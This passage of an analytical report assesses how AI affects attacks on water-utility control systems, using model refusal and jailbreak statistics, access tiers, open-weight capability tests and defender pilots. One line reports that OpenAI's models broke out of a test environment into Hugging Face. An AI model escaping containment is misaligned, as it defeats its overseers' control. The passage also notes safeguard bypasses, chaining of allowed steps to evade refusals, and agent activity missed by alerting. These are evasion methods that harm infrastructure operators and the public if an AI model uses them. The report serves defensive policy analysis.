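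The change fits what the FBI found at one victim before the July update. It is more dangerous than locking operators out of a controller, which they usually notice, because a disabled safety system may go unnoticed until something else fails. Geller also says the group carried out the earlier attacks on US water utilities, which is firmer than anything federal agencies said publicly in August.

### Faster use of old weaknesses

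The experts who spoke to Sabin said AI had reduced the time and expertise attackers need to understand specialised equipment and exploit existing weaknesses, but they did not think it had fundamentally changed how attackers get into industrial systems. Mueller said attackers might once have had to obtain a controller or work through its technical manuals before they could target it. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace said AI gives attackers "more speed and reach" but the old problems remain, such as exposed equipment and systems that operators can't simply switch off.

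This is compatible with the August warning. The agencies called the AI-written scripts "an evolution in threat actor capabilities", but the weaknesses they listed were known flaws, poor configuration and inadequate passwords. Their recommendations were also familiar, including taking controllers off the internet, installing fixes and restricting who can make changes. These measures apply whether a person or a model wrote the attacker's script.

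AI saves attackers little time if a controller has no password, but it could save them much more if they need a working exploit for a published flaw to get in.

Brian Proctor, chief executive of Frenos, which sells security testing, is more pessimistic. He told The Record that the activity in the August warning was the first half of an operation to cause physical effects, and that "the second half is cheap once the first half is done". Laboratory results only partly support him. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, agents that could already change a relevant value did much better on a single tank than on linked tanks, even when given a description of the process. Proctor is therefore more likely to be right about a simple pump station than about a large treatment works, where an attacker may control a device without knowing what it does.

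## Safeguards, restricted access and help for defenders

The attackers in the August warning had AI write scripts to use against Siemens controllers. How much a model helps such people depends on its safeguards as well as its ability, and many tests measure only the ability. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards for Zero Energy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the exploit scores OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra also come from a version with fewer restrictions than ordinary customers get. Such results can greatly overstate how much help the public would get from a model.

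### How often models refuse

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards. OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests. A fast filter checks whether the conversation concerns cybersecurity, and if it does, a second AI model assesses the answer and can block it. OpenAI also reviews suspicious accounts and can restrict or ban them.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often its models comply with advanced cyber requests, such as requests to develop several exploits that work together. GPT-5.6 Sol, the ordinary model, completed 1.5% of them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for approved security specialists, completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for the previous specialist model.

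The two 5.6 models differ much less in ability. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber from Sol and compared them on four tests of finding or exploiting flaws, and each model did better on two. The main difference is that GPT-5.6-Cyber, the restricted model, refuses fewer requests, so an attacker with ordinary access to Sol should get much less help than Sol's test scores suggest.

OpenAI runs a programme called Daybreak that gives approved defenders less restricted models. The system card reports how the programme's lower tier, Daybreak Blue, changed the share of requests that two models completed:

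| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | GPT-6 Astra, standard | GPT-6 Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a trial exploit to confirm a flaw | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attack to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Advanced cyber requests | 1.5% | 2.0% | Not stated | 3.5% |

Blue removes Sol's outer filters but keeps the model's own training. The filters evidently did most of the blocking for trial exploits. Removing them made almost no difference for the advanced requests, so Sol's training must account for nearly all of those refusals.

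Attackers can try to trick a model into answering requests it would otherwise refuse. OpenAI tested its models on prompts that automated attackers had written to do this, and reports that Astra refused 91.5% of those about cybersecurity (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%), compared with 59.0% for Sol (53.9% to 64.1%). The intervals are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the improvement. SecurityWeek gives the same figures but attributes them to OpenAI, so its article isn't independent confirmation.

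The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage over earlier models, because OpenAI had instructed the automated attackers to beat those models. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, so Astra had probably learned to do more than recognise attacks it had seen in training.

The 59.0% comes from deliberately deceptive prompts given to the model without its outer filters, which is why it differs from Sol's near-total refusal of advanced requests. For the same reason, the 8.5% of prompts that Astra failed to refuse is not the share that would get through in ordinary use. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeded would be about 59%. Real attempts aren't independent, and someone who keeps trying may lose their account.

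People have bypassed the safeguards of closed models, both in research and in real attacks. OpenAI found further weaknesses in Astra's safeguards through its own searches and says it has acted on them. Four outside firms found no weaknesses that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious bypass.

None of these refusal rates covers requests about industrial equipment separately. OpenAI includes disruption of industrial control systems among the catastrophic scenarios its safeguards should prevent. But its refusal tests concentrate on exploits, and the attackers who took over water controllers apparently didn't need one. A request for a script that reads values from a controller may look like ordinary maintenance, and OpenAI acknowledges that users can combine individually allowed steps to cause harm. Models may therefore refuse such requests much less often.

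### Who gets the less restricted models

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 and gave selected organisations early access through Project Glasswing. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* explains that companies used such previews to let trusted businesses and the US government improve their defences before attackers had similar models. Anthropic has since released models in pairs, such as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which differ in their safeguards.

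Makers of industrial equipment seem to have missed this head start. Corman (2026), who founded a project to protect water utilities from destructive attacks, told a US House committee in May that Glasswing included no makers of industrial control systems. Other participants could not easily have done the work for them, because most of these makers keep their code secret. Anthropic may have added some since then.

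OpenAI has restricted access in stages. The Next Web reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went to only 20 government-approved partners when it came out in June. In August OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers. By November, OpenAI was applying these rules:

| Access | Who qualifies | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | General models with full safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved organisations, and approved adults with a paid plan, verified identity and a hardware security key | Fewer refusals on some models, but not on Astra |
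| Daybreak Red | Separately approved organisations | Fewer refusals on more models, including Astra, and access to GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with a further approval | The newest specialist model |

In September, OpenAI planned to extend Astra's advanced cyber abilities to Blue. Two months later, Blue customers still got both Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with standard safeguards. The 92% figure for trial exploits therefore comes from a version of Astra that they can't use.

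Utilities and government agencies can apply, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval, even to an organisation that has signed a contract. It considers, among other things, how much an applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely, which probably favours a security company over a small town's water department.

OpenAI also advises Daybreak customers to run security work in environments isolated from the open internet and sensitive production systems. This is sensible because OpenAI's own models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, and an AI-written attack destroyed one of Forescout's controllers. But a small waterworks is unlikely to have a spare copy of its plant for such work.

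Small organisations may still benefit through their suppliers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that OpenAI lets companies such as IBM, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks build the models into security products and services. But a safeguard that blocks an attacker's trial exploit also blocks an engineer who needs to know whether a flaw is dangerous. Axios found that the leading models had frequently refused many defenders' requests. Refusals also slowed participants in RAND's trial, and OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends.

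### What open-weight models change

Approval rules can't control a model that anyone can download. AISI points out that developers can monitor users, filter answers or ban accounts only while they control access, and that they lose this control permanently once they publish a model's files. They can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the files can often undo that training easily. Open models also benefit defenders. A utility, for example, could run one on its own computers without sending details of its network to an AI company.

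In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its files by the 27th. CAISI (2026) gives these results, including some for GLM-5.2, which had been the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
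|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones | Not stated | 1 of 10 | Up to 7 of 10 |
| Exploits giving full control, on ExploitBench | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

Kimi K3 was clearly weaker than the best US models, especially at writing exploits. But the testers had switched off the US models' outer safeguards, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The table therefore compares what the models can do, and is weak evidence of how much each would help the public. If a strong closed model refuses most of an attacker's requests, a weaker model that refuses none of them could help the attacker more. Retesting the closed models with their safeguards on would show which models help more, at least for attackers who don't get round the safeguards.

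AISI's estimate that open-weight models lag by four to seven months is based on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. CSIS gives a wider range for Chinese models, open-weight or not. It reports that most assessments suggest China either already has models with similar abilities to the leading US ones or will develop them in slightly less than a year. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 doesn't estimate a lag, but the model's average of 17 steps on The Last Ones is close to Claude Opus 4.6's 16. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, five months before Kimi K3 came out, and that gap fits AISI's range.

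Complete runs are a much weaker basis for estimating the lag. They would suggest a shorter one, since Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range only three months before Kimi K3 did. But one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, and Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps. By late November, AISI had published no cyber assessment of a newer open-weight model, so its figures can't show whether the gap has changed since the summer.

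Kimi K3's failure to write full exploits protects infrastructure less than it might seem. ExploitBench uses flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser, but many attackers get into utilities through exposed equipment or stolen passwords. In the Frenos test, the best foreign open-weight model already produced successful plans for industrial attacks more than a third of the time.

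### What defenders have found and fixed

The same abilities can help the people who run government systems. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, published by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre in June 2026, describes a month-long British pilot in which teams from nine government organisations used leading AI models to search their public code. The teams built their own tools and met weekly, adopting whatever had worked best. One team had a series of AI agents challenge one another's findings before a person checked them. Another ran conventional scanning software and gave the results to a model to investigate.

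The teams identified 407 weaknesses, some of which could have exposed data or let an outsider run code. They fixed all the critical ones and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. The AI cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding, though that excludes the salaries of the people who checked the results.

This is good evidence that AI can help a government find weaknesses cheaply. It doesn't show how many the teams would have found without AI, because no comparison group searched the same code with ordinary tools. The centre says the models traced flaws from one service to another, which conventional scanners can't do, but it doesn't say how many findings depended on this. The total also includes weaknesses that staff already knew about and had protected against by other means. The next phase will cover private code, which departments must review more carefully before sharing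 it with an AI company.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports a two-week search for weaknesses in a copy of the cloud platform used by its own researchers. The copy had the same defences as the original but contained no real data. Starting with an ordinary researcher's access, one model found a way to reach other users' work. The attack combined five steps that AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed. Finding it cost less than £150, and the AI used in the whole exercise cost less than £1,000.

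Those costs are misleading on their own because checking the results also takes staff time. AISI's easiest method to start was having a model read the source code, but this produced many alarming reports of flaws that turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit. Only senior engineers who knew the platform could sort through the reports, so this method took the most staff time overall. A small organisation could easily afford the AI but have nobody able to judge its findings.

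A malicious insider, or someone with a stolen researcher's account, might have found the same route for the same £150. The AI agent was working inside a real organisation's defences, and a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of its activity, although AISI's more advanced monitoring recognised some of it.

The results of four searches show how much repair depends on who controls the software:

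| Search | Flaws found | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, in open-source software | 5,087 reported to maintainers | 629 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, in one operating system | More than 400 | Not stated |
| UK government pilot | 407 | All critical ones, total not stated |
| AISI's cloud platform | Several serious ones | All of those |

AISI and the government departments could repair their own systems, but Anthropic has to wait for maintainers, many of them volunteers, to fix the flaws it finds. When OpenAI announced in August how many operating-system flaws it had found, it was still reporting them to the people responsible for the software. A water utility is often in a worse position than any of them, because it has to wait for a fix and then for an outage to install it. CSIS argues that defenders need help with access, prioritisation and repair together, and notes that the strongest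 results so far come from controlled tests and pilots.

### Texas and the small water utilities

Project Watershed 250, which the White House launched in Texas on 31 August 2026, is the largest attempt to bring this kind of help to water systems. The six-month pilot is free for participating utilities. Texas Cyber Command promises them security assessments and hands-on help with repairs in *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot*. Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) lists 13 companies providing services, including Microsoft, Google, Dragos and Forescout.

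Route Fifty's *White House launches water cybersecurity pilot in Texas* (2026) reports that officials were already developing the programme before the summer's attacks and plan to extend it nationwide. The launch announcement gives no target number of utilities and no measure of success. Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems and 3,000 wastewater plants. Reaching them all within six months would mean handling about 400 a week, so the programme is more likely to help a selected group. Results from that group may not hold for utilities that lacked the staff to apply.

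*The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), an opinion article in CyberScoop, argues that such pilots are well intentioned but leave the underlying problems in place. About 45,000 US water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, and many lack the money, staff and expertise to protect themselves. The article also says about 80% of all US water systems lack basic security measures, though it takes this figure from a senator's press release.

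The government has little power to make utilities improve. The EPA tried to extend its rules to cybersecurity in 2023, but backed down after legal challenges and opposition from the water industry. A Senate bill now proposes security standards and $600 million a year for water cybersecurity. Split equally among the nearly 50,000 systems the article counts, that would give each about $12,000 a year, far less than the cost of one employee. The money would probably achieve more if it paid for specialists who visit many utilities.

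The main weakness of these utilities is exposed controllers with poor password protection, which the July attackers used. AI that finds new flaws doesn't address this. An operator can fix both problems without AI, but someone has to know that the controller is exposed and have the time and skill to disconnect it without interrupting the water supply. For a small utility, the pilot's hands-on repairs are therefore likely to be more useful than its AI tools. Counting the exposed controllers that Watershed's partners take offline would measure its benefit better than counting the flaws they find.
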